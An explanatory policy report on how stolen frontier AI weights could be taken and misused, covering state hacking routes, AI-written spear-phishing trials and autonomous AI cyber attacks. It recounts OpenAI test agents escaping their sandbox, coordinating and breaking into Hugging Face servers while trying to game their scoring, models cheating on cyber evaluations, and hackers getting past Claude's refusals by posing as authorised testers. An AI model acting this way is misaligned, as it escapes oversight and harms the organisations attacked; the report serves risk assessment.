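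North Korea steals to fund itself. The FBI blamed it for taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the UK and US governments held it responsible for WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack that disrupted the NHS. It also places workers in Western technology companies under false identities. In 2024 the American security training company KnowBe4 discovered that a software engineer it had just hired was North Korean, after the engineer began loading malware onto a company laptop. RAND cites a claim that the country spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations, but the figure is rough and old because it comes from a defector the BBC interviewed in 2015.

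The premises of the threat claim could all hold more easily for North Korea than for most attackers. It is interested in fraud, as criminal gangs are, but has a state's ability to steal. Sanctions make it hard for North Korea to buy AI chips openly, but it would need only a few to run a stolen model, and its many agents abroad could rent them with its plentiful stolen money.

Iran has a record of stealing research in bulk. In 2018 US prosecutors charged nine Iranians with taking more than 30 terabytes of data from about 320 universities worldwide, including some in Britain, on behalf of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and other clients. The hackers mainly tricked professors into giving up their passwords. Universities are much easier to break into than a frontier developer's weight servers. Iran could also use a capable model in its cyber attacks and its surveillance of dissidents abroad.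 Like North Korea, it would have to get round sanctions to run one, but only on a small scale.

Russia's foreign intelligence service has shown it can break into companies that AI developers depend on. In 2020 it hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In late 2023 the same service broke into the email accounts of senior staff at Microsoft, and it later gained access to some of the company's source code. Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud provider at the time. It said it had found no evidence that the intruders reached customer-facing systems. Russia has fallen well behind the US and China in AI, which gives it a reason to steal model weights.

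China probably has the strongest combination of motive and ability. If US accusations of industrial-scale distillation are right, Chinese companies badly want the capabilities of American models. In 2024 the UK government blamed a Chinese state-affiliated group for hacking the Electoral Commission. Chinese law requires people who find software flaws to report them to the state, and Chinese hackers have reportedly used flaws disclosed in this way. RAND describes how a Chinese group obtained an American intelligence agency's hacking tool at least four years before the flaw behind it became public. Chinese companies already run models with trillions of parameters, so China could run a stolen one on a large scale and study how it was built.

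On this record, all four states can probably mount OC4 operations, and China and Russia are the most likely to be capable of OC5 operations. RAND's evidence about the top of the scale comes largely from leaks about American agencies, such as the CIA tools that WikiLeaks published in 2017, so estimates of what Chinese or Russian services can do at their best are partly guesses by analogy. RAND's experts also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels.

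### The 38 routes and who can use them

RAND's 38 routes, which it calls attack vectors, fall into nine categories. For each route, the experts estimated the chance that one operation would succeed. RAND converted their answers into scores from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), with each score covering a range of 20 percentage points. The table gives the score of the easiest route in each category.

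| Category | Routes | What the attacker does | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to run commands on the developer's machines | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing credentials | 4 | Obtains staff passwords or keys by trickery, guesswork or carelessness | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks or forges the checks that decide who gets in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
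| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | Finds a badly configured system or a less protected copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Attacks the software for building and running models, or queries the model to copy it | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches isolated networks, taps lines or picks up stray signals | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Plants a device, enters a building or takes equipment | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
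| Suppliers | 3 | Goes through a company that provides software, equipment or services | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants staff, or gains influence over the company | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The number of promising routes, those scoring 4 or more, rises steeply at OC3. An amateur has none and a lone professional has only two: exploiting flaws the victim has failed to patch, and tricking staff. Of the 38 routes, 13 are promising at OC3, 18 at OC4 and 29 at OC5. Nine routes score 1 for everyone below OC4 but higher for states, although RAND's text gives the number as eight. They include planting an employee, getting past physical access controls and an armed break-in. A developer that defends itself only against criminals could therefore overlook these routes.

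RAND's scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, and they count an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so they don't estimate the chance of stealing a frontier model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a real campaign usually chains several routes together. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole theft has a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Each step would be harder against a well-defended developer.

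Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. An operation with a 10% chance of success, tried 20 times, would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a developer that catches one attempt can tighten its defences before the next. But a state that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year can keep trying after many failures, and some of its attempts will go unnoticed.

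### How these routes have worked in the past

RAND looked for a real attack that had used each route and found one for the great majority. Many of these attacks involved organisations with more security experience than a young AI company has.

In 2021, attackers used software flaws to break into the Electoral Commission's email server, and could reach the names and addresses of about 40 million voters. After investigating, the Information Commissioner's Office found in 2024 that Microsoft had issued fixes for those flaws months before the break-in, but the commission had not installed them. RAND instead attributes the breach to a newer flaw that Microsoft took months to fix properly. A lone professional could exploit a failure to install available fixes.

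An attacker can get into a company's systems by deceiving a member of staff, as happened at Uber in 2022. According to RAND, targeted deception alone got the hacker past both the password and the second login check. The hacker then used those credentials to reach Uber's security software. A London jury later found that a teenager from Oxford, a member of Lapsus$, was responsible. Requiring a physical key to log in would have made the breach much harder.

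States usually have more options once they are inside a network. During the SolarWinds campaign, the Russian attackers forged Microsoft login tokens to get into victims' cloud accounts without stealing a password for each one. RAND gives even OC5 a score of only 4 for this category of attack, which targets the access-control system itself.

Developers sometimes expose data by accident, which lets outsiders take it without breaking in. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of internal data through a badly configured link in a public code repository. The researchers had meant to share some training data, but the link also gave access to backups of two employees' computers, including passwords and internal messages. Nobody is known to have misused the link, but the incident shows how an attacker could avoid the security around the original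 data by taking a less protected copy.

A developer's security also depends partly on the security of its suppliers. In 2013 criminals reached customers' payment data at the American retailer Target by using the access of a contractor that looked after its heating and air conditioning. An AI developer has many more suppliers than a retailer does in positions that matter for security, including cloud providers, chip makers, data-centre contractors and the people who write the free software its systems run on.

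Insiders at technology companies have also sold their access. In 2014 and 2015 Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter manager, took a luxury watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars from a Saudi official and looked up the private details of critics of the Saudi government. A US jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. RAND gives bribery and extortion a 4 at OC3 but planting a new employee only a 1. The second score looks too low now, because North Korea's false job applicants have shown that remote hiring makes it easy to plant staff. A planted employee would still need access to the weights, which a developer can restrict to a small number of trusted people. Insider risk was one of the points on which RAND's experts agreed most.

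Attackers can use physical access to breach a network that has no internet connection. In 2008 a foreign intelligence service got malicious code into US military networks, including classified ones, after someone plugged an infected memory stick into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment around 2010, also reached isolated machines. RAND notes that it used at least four zero-days. RAND also scores a military takeover of the building, giving it 2 for OC5 attackers and 1 for all others.

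RAND mostly assumed that the attacker would be a foreign state working in secret. A government can also use its police, courts and soldiers to obtain weights held on servers in its own territory, and RAND expects a developer to find that much harder to resist. Putting copies of a model in overseas data centres therefore exposes it to the host government as well as to foreign hackers.

### AI agents as intruders

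RAND's scores date from 2024, when people had to do most of the work of a break-in. That changed quickly, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. In an earlier experiment, people who had help from 2025 language models did not do significantly better at a set of hacking challenges than people without it, and they almost never solved the hardest ones. When RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it solved each of them in under an hour, using prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. The whole set cost less than $20, well within an OC1 attacker's $1,000 budget. But the challenges were self-contained puzzles with known solutions, and a large company's network is much harder to break into.

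The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed what AI agents could do against a real company. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, including an unreleased research model, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete and began looking for ways to cheat. They found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software, used it to get online, and collected login details that Hugging Face's users had left exposed.

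Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They went from a foothold on a single machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some took on tasks to help the others, and one assigned work to hundreds of them.

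There is no sign that the agents took private weights. OpenAI's account of what they obtained includes credentials, data from private datasets and four private code repositories, but no models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, so they had little reason to look for weights. Their failure to take any is therefore weak evidence that Hugging Face's private models were safe, since a thief with the same access but a different aim might have targeted them.

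Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI responded by moving the weights of the research model and related models into restricted storage and removing copies from their original research locations. It did this to contain the models, and did not report that anyone had stolen the weights. But spare copies in research systems fit RAND's category of less protected copies, and RAND gives OC4 attackers more than an 80% chance of making use of such a copy at an average company.

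By RAND's definitions, finding new flaws and taking over a technology company's servers takes about ten professionals several months, but OpenAI's agents did it in days. The attack would have been expensive, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a gang could not simply rent the same models with the safeguards off. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models also hacked real systems during testing.

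AI agents help most with the digital routes, where they can search for flaws and try passwords faster than people can. They cannot easily carry a memory stick into a data centre, and bribing an engineer still carries considerable risk for the people involved. The gap in capability between a lone hacker and a gang is therefore likely to shrink faster than the gap between a gang and an intelligence service, which can combine hacking with spies, legal powers and physical operations.

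Agents also create a new kind of insider. OpenAI had given its agents credentials for the software server, and they misused that access for weeks before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which the on-call staff traced to the test but advised did not need to be stopped. A developer can screen its employees and limit how many can reach the weights, but it now has to apply similar limits to thousands of agents, which may work through the night and share any access they find.

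## Mass spear-phishing

Researchers have measured mass spear-phishing more directly than any other harm an attacker could do with stolen weights, because they can send harmless versions to real people and count who falls for them. In a phishing message, the sender poses as someone the recipient trusts and asks them to follow a link, open a file, enter a password or send money. A spear-phishing message also includes details about the individual recipient, such as a current project or a colleague's name.

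### Why tailored messages used to be rare

An attacker can send the same message to a million people for very little money, but tailoring it to each person takes work. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) timed themselves researching four people and writing to them by hand. Research took an average of 23 minutes per person, and writing took another 10. At that rate, one person working full time would need about 30 years to write to 100,000 people.

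*Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) explains that the time needed to tailor each spear-phishing message protected most of the public. An attacker who has to spend time on each target picks the few most valuable ones, such as executives and politicians, and sends everyone else crude mass mailings. The security company Barracuda Networks found that spear-phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches.

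A language model can do most of the slow work in spear-phishing. It can search public web pages, pick out what concerns the right person, summarise it as a profile, choose a plausible sender and write the message. Ordinary software sends the messages and records who clicks. The attacker still has to arrange addresses to send from and get a password or a payment from the people who click.

Hazell demonstrated the research and writing stages in 2023. A script collected the Wikipedia page of every British MP elected in 2019, GPT-3.5 condensed the pages into biographies, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used these to write individual emails to more than 600 MPs. Hazell's headline cost is a fraction of a cent per email, but elsewhere in the paper he gives a few cents for GPT-4. The work took a few hours, and Hazell had no formal background in cyber security.

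Hazell also tried an open model built on LLaMA, the Meta model whose weights had recently leaked. Some of its emails were about as good as GPT-3.5's, and others were irrelevant. Hazell did not send any of the emails to MPs, so the study is evidence about their cost and fluency, not about how many MPs would have believed them. Hazell also conceded that parts of the emails were "exaggerated or contrived".

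### A trial on 101 people

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial in which Heiding and colleagues actually sent their emails to 101 people. They recruited the participants mostly through universities, told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", and assigned them at random to four groups. GPT-4o researched the targets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the automated emails. The team ran the trial in 2024 and first released the results that December. Both models were well out of date by the time the journal version appeared in 2026.

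| Group | What they received | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An adapted spam email | 12% |
| Human experts | An email that the researchers wrote for university people in general | 54% |
| Fully automated | An individual email, researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Automated with human help | The same, with corrections by the researchers | 56% |

The researchers graded the tool's profiles as accurate and sufficiently detailed for 88% of targets. For another 8% the tool found the right person but little information, and for 4% it described somebody else. The participants had given their university and field when they signed up, which made them easier to find than strangers. Human help added little. In the group that received it, the researchers corrected 8% of the profiles and 48% of the texts, mostly by changing a word or two.

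Each group had only about 25 people, so the percentages are rough. A 54% click rate among 25 people has a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 25), or about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 34% to 74%. The difference between two such groups is uncertain by about 28 points either way. The 42-point gap between the automated emails and the spam is too large to be chance. But the equal scores for AI and experts do not show that the two are equally good, because the trial could easily have missed a 20-point difference.

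The expert group was also an odd benchmark. Everyone in it got the same email about a research project, so the trial did not compare AI with a person who had studied each target. By mistake, 11 of the 24 recipients got a version with a much larger link. Eight of them clicked, compared with five of the other 13, but the gap could be due to chance.

### A trial on 7,741 university staff

A far larger trial produced lower click rates, and the human writer clearly outperformed the models. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The researchers started with only email addresses and found public information about 4,010 of the staff. Small open-weight models running on a single graphics card wrote tailored emails to 3,310 of these people. A senior researcher wrote to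 another 100, spending seven minutes on each email. The rest of the staff got one of two generic emails.

The AI-tailored emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 24.2% for the human-tailored ones and about 4% for the generic ones. There were few human-written emails, but the human's true rate was probably between 16% and 33%, still above the AI's 10.0%. Heiding and colleagues had found no such gap, possibly because they used much stronger models and a weaker human benchmark.

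A fairer estimate of the effect of AI tailoring is that it raised clicks by around 70%, rather than almost tripling them as Czybik and colleagues conclude. Their figure overstates the effect because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information, who may differ in other ways, for instance by using their email less. The 70% estimate instead uses the click rate on generic emails among staff who did have public information. That rate averaged about 6%, and ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the email and on how much information there was.

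All these rates might be higher elsewhere, because the university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious. In a survey with less warning, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated AI-written spear-phishing emails as less suspicious than real spear-phishing emails and, on average, slightly less suspicious than harmless emails. But people may judge emails differently in a paid survey than when clearing a work inbox.

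### Defences against phishing

Tailored messages are hard for mail filters to detect because they read like normal correspondence and differ from one another. Czybik and colleagues had the university's commercial filter let their emails through during the trial. When they tested the filter on their attacks, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. A real campaign would be easier to detect once it had been running for a while, because attackers tend to reuse senders and web addresses. Czybik and colleagues say the sender names would have revealed their own campaign.

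Language models can also detect phishing emails. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails from the trial, so detection depends heavily on the model. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to rule out frequent false alarms, because a filter that wrongly blocked 15% of genuine mail would still have a 5% chance of letting all 18 through. Screening a thousand emails would cost between $3 and $9 with the newer models that Heiding and colleagues priced.

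Phishing-resistant sign-in protects people even when they believe a phishing message. With a passkey, the user's phone or computer holds a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from a website. The device answers only the genuine site, so a fake sign-in page collects nothing that an attacker can reuse. When people sign in with a password instead, a fake page can collect it, and can often collect a one-time code too and pass it to the real site before it expires.

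The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, found passkeys at least as secure as a strong password with two-step verification, according to Brussels Signal's *UK cyber security centre recommends ditching passwords for passkeys* (2026). The NCSC announced in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* that it would start recommending them wherever a service supports them. Passkeys do not stop anyone from opening an infected file or paying a false invoice. For payments, the best protection is to check the request through another channel, such as a phone number already on file.

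Czybik and colleagues describe the evidence on staff training as mixed, and recommend planning for some people to click even after training. Organisations can limit the damage by giving each account access only to what its owner needs. Clicks are a poor measure of harm. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which recommends also counting how many people give away their credentials and how many report the message. A single prompt report can let a security team delete the email from everyone else's inbox.

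### What a campaign against 100,000 people might earn

Heiding and colleagues estimate an attacker's income per email by multiplying the click rate by the average payoff, which they put at $136, and by the chance that a click leads to money. They could find no reliable figure for that chance, so they used the rates at which visitors to commercial websites become customers. These range from 0.6% for property to 7.9% for food and drink, with a median of 2.35%.

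An automated email costs about four cents in AI use and one cent for the web domain it is sent from. Building the tool takes 260 hours of work, valued at $16,120. An attacker in a country with average wages would recover that after 2,832 targets at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the median and 45,860 at the lowest. At the median rate, full automation earns $98 an hour more than an ordinary job, compared with $1.20 more for the expert emails. These figures overstate the attacker's profit because they leave out the time it takes to turn clicks into money.

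If these assumptions held for 100,000 people, 54,000 would click and about 1,270 would lose money. The attacker would take about $173,000 and spend $5,000 on running costs. But a 54% click rate among university volunteers is a poor guide to the general public, and the estimate leaves out filters and passkeys. The table below uses the Braunschweig click rate instead, and assumes that filters stop half the emails and passkeys protect half of the remaining victims. Both fractions are illustrative guesses.

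| Step | Share who remain | People |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends an email | | 100,000 |
| It gets past the filters | 50% | 50,000 |
| The recipient clicks | 10% | 5,000 |
| The click would lead to money | 2.35% | 118 |
| No passkey prevents the loss | 50% | 59 |

At $136 each, 59 victims would bring in about $8,000. That covers the running costs, but the attacker would need six campaigns of this size to recover the cost of the tool. At the highest conversion rate, the attacker would take in about $27,000 and make a profit on the first campaign. At the lowest, the income would be about $2,000 and every campaign would lose money. Whether mass spear-phishing is profitable therefore depends heavily on the conversion rate, which nobody has measured.

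An attacker needs only one success to get into an organisation. Suppose 2.35% of clicks give away a usable password and the attacker emails 1,000 employees, with no filter blocking the messages. The chance of getting at least one password is about 90% with a 10% click rate, and about 75% with the 6% rate for generic emails. Tailoring adds least against large organisations, where generic phishing already has a good chance of working.

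### What attackers are doing with AI

In January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would give novices a significant boost in social engineering, from a low base, and skilled attackers a smaller one. In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* said attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to research victims and deceive them. The NCSC expected this to increase the volume and impact of attacks without creating new kinds. According to CPO Magazine, the agency's annual review later that year reported that state-backed groups were using AI for fully automated spear-phishing campaigns.

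The NCSC's latest warning focuses on old software flaws rather than spear-phishing. In November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that attackers can now find and exploit these flaws on a huge scale, and warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents as a result (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Industry reports disagree about how good AI phishing has become. *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes EvilTokens, a phishing service for criminals, whose AI-enabled attacks rose by 1,380% in 2026. The service uses AI to personalise messages as well as to send more of them. In December, Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026) argued that real campaigns are much sloppier than the warnings suggest. Both accounts could be accurate. A percentage rise that large usually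 starts from a small number, and Proofpoint, which sells email security, probably sees more clumsy messages than ones that fool everyone.

### What a stolen frontier model would add

Cheap and open models already write good phishing emails, so a gang would gain little by stealing a frontier model to write them. The models in the Braunschweig trial had at most 14 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as the one-trillion-parameter model described earlier. They produced tailored emails for about three cents each, including graphics card rental. AI accounts for $4,000 of the cost of the campaign against 100,000 people, so a thief with a private copy could save at most that much and would have to pay for a server.

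Removing the stolen model's refusals would not help attackers much either. Heiding and colleagues got past refusals by slightly rewording their requests, and the models they tested never refused to research a target. Developers can't easily fix this, because a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. The NCSC expected most groups to rely on commercial and open-source models.

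A stronger model might do better research. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles than their small models had. The small models did worst with the people who had the most public information. The emails sent to those people kept less of the personal detail, and 6.3% of them clicked, compared with more than 12% of the others. The lower click rate may simply mean that they were more careful. But ministers, senior officials and executives also have long public records, so a model that used such records well would be most useful against the targets a hostile state cares about.

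As a rough estimate of the room for improvement, if a better model matched the human writer's 24.2% click rate, the discounted campaign would produce about 142 victims instead of 59. An attacker might get much of that improvement from a larger open-weight model, so the benefit of theft depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the stolen one.

Long conversations are a more promising use for a frontier model than single emails. A fraudster or spy may write to someone for weeks before asking for anything. A model doing this has to remember what it has claimed, stay in character and judge when the other person is ready. One slip can end the deception, so small differences in ability could matter more than they do in a single email. A model could also run thousands of these correspondences at once, far more than the few a person can manage. Hazell foresaw this use in 2023, but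 both trials tested only single emails.

A stolen model could also be used in phone scams. Hazell noted that scammers were already cloning voices to convince people that a relative was in distress. Voice cloning does not require a stolen model, but a frontier model that handles speech directly could answer unexpected questions in the cloned voice without an awkward pause.

A stolen copy would also free the attacker from account bans and the developer's logs. Hazell saw such controls as a strong reason to keep capable models behind a service, and warned that open models would weaken them. An open-weight model offers the same freedom but is less capable. Having both the freedom and the greater capability is worth little to a gang sending 100,000 emails, but could be worth much more to an intelligence service deceiving a few hundred British officials over several months. A ban would cut off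 all of its conversations at once, and the developer could identify the targets from its logs.

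## Cyber attacks with an unrestricted model

Phishing often gets an attacker no further than one employee's account or laptop. Turning that into a serious attack on a hospital or a ministry takes more work. In plain terms, an intrusion has five stages:

- Reconnaissance: choosing a target and looking for ways in, such as outdated software that anyone on the internet can reach.
- Entry: tricking staff, using a stolen password or exploiting a software flaw.
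- Escalation: turning an ordinary user's access into an administrator's.
- Movement: going from one machine to the next until the attacker controls those that matter.
- Action: copying data, encrypting it or disrupting equipment.

The attacker also has to avoid detection throughout. Models can now do most of this work by themselves on small, poorly defended networks. They are worse at staying hidden, and there is little evidence on how well they choose targets, because testers usually give them a target.

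Much of the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A thief would also have the models largely without safeguards, so such tests are a fair guide to what stolen weights could do.

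### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, up from 14 in its paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words.

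Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, six more than the next best model. The table adds results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, and from the findings on Claude Opus 5 that AISI gave Anthropic in July. Cooling Tower, a second range, simulates an attack on an industrial plant's control system.

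| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not solved | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | Not solved |

The ranking of these models is uncertain because each made only ten attempts. A model that succeeded three times could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and one that succeeded eight times, between 44% and 97%. The longer-term trend is clearer. On a smaller budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

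Step counts can overstate progress because the later steps take longer. The best run in AISI's paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, but an expert would need only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for those 22. In July AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to be cautious about any single score.

### What the simulations lack

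The Last Ones has no security team, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Its designers also built a route through the network for the attacker to find, whereas a real network may not have one.

AISI's newer range, Doing Life, adds anti-virus software on every machine, disables old and insecure protocols, and requires signed network traffic so that an intruder cannot tamper with it. No model had solved it by July, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. The range still only records detections, whereas someone at a real company might disconnect the first compromised machine within minutes.

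Evidence from tests with more defences is mixed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI agents could alter their attack code to get past defences on individual machines, but left warning signals and struggled to sustain a long attack after getting in. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC observed in March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But models have had some success on CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular with simulated employees who may notice something wrong and monitoring that responds to the attacker. On nine of its scenarios, Anthropic measured an overall solve rate of 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for the stronger Mythos 5.

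An attack that is easy to detect can still succeed if nobody is monitoring the network. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents spread from one machine to many in under 13 hours. An organisation with nobody on duty overnight could lose control of its network before staff returned.

### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI also measures progress with a large set of shorter hacking tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a website. It estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

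In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

The tasks have become too easy to measure the best models well. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Results also depend on the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task the best models can complete, measured in expert time, from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task takes 12 hours, but it is more relevant to theft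 because a thief would choose their own budget.

### Finding flaws that nobody has fixed

The ranges contain mostly known weaknesses, which a careful organisation would have removed. Zero-days are a greater threat to such an organisation because no fix is available yet.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that had extra protections. It combined some of them into an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. It used others to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber security, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's general release on 3 September. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved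 34.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) put its strongest model that month, Claude Mythos 5.1, in the lower of two risk tiers because the model still needed human input for large operations and had shown no "novel offensive capability". The companies define their levels differently, so the ratings do not show which model is more dangerous. Both companies concluded that their models needed extra safeguards against hackers before general release.

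### Attacks on real organisations

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers used an AI-powered tool called Artex, which can automate attacks and hit many organisations in quick succession, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). China routinely denies such accusations.

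The reporting does not say which model Artex ran on or how much of the work the AI did. The hackers could have rented a closed model under false names, downloaded an open one or used a stolen one. The breaches are therefore no evidence of weight theft, though they are strong evidence that state hackers want AI for espionage.

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The hackers told Claude that it was doing authorised security tests and split the attack into harmless-looking tasks. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords, so the hackers had to check its work.

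A year later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search automatically for software flaws and had found several zero-days in a major security product. Finding zero-days used to be work for specialists, but *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

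| Attack | Model | How the attackers got it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Claude | Accounts on Anthropic's service |
| Search for flaws in a security product, 2026 | Claude | Accounts on Anthropic's service |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI models, one of them unreleased | OpenAI was testing them with some safeguards off |
| Credential theft through exposed AI servers, 2026 | Models the victims were running | Hijacking |
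| Breaches of US agencies with Artex, 2026 | Not public | Not public |

None of these attacks is known to have used stolen weights. The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to showing what a stolen model could do, because the agents were running without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public service had at the time of the attack and concluded that they would have prevented it. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but its conclusion fits the other evidence on what safeguards block.

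### What an attacker gains without safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the general public, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1 and differs only in its safeguards. When Fable's filters detect a request for offensive hacking, the service usually sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A thief who copied Fable's weights would therefore have the full abilities of Mythos.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must turn one of a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to take control. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 22. In this test, a thief with Mythos 5.1 would therefore succeed 98% of the time, while an ordinary customer limited to Opus 4.8 would succeed less than 9% of the time. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so neither figure is the chance of breaking into a real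 computer.

Safeguards also create a record of attempted misuse. In OpenAI's test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help. If the same rate applied to an attacker who needed ten such answers, they would have to make about 118 attempts, leaving OpenAI with about 108 refusals to investigate. OpenAI would have no such record if the attacker used a private copy.

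With a stolen copy of the model, the 2025 hackers would not have needed to disguise their attack as a series of innocent tasks, but the model would still have made up passwords.

### What still limits the attacker

Hacking skill matters less than it did. AISI's researchers found that letting a model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved its results by up to 59%, and raising the limit takes no technical knowledge. An attacker still has to pick a worthwhile target, recognise when the model is wrong and make use of what it obtains, such as a list of hospital passwords.

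The computing needed for an attack is not prohibitively expensive. At the $15 per million output tokens that providers charged for Kimi K3, a full attempt at The Last Ones would cost at most $1,500, and probably much less because providers charge less for text the model only reads. With eight successes in ten attempts, each successful attack would cost at most about $1,900. An expert working for 20 hours at $100 an hour would cost $2,000. The saving is small at these rates, but a gang can start another copy of a model much more easily than it can recruit another expert.

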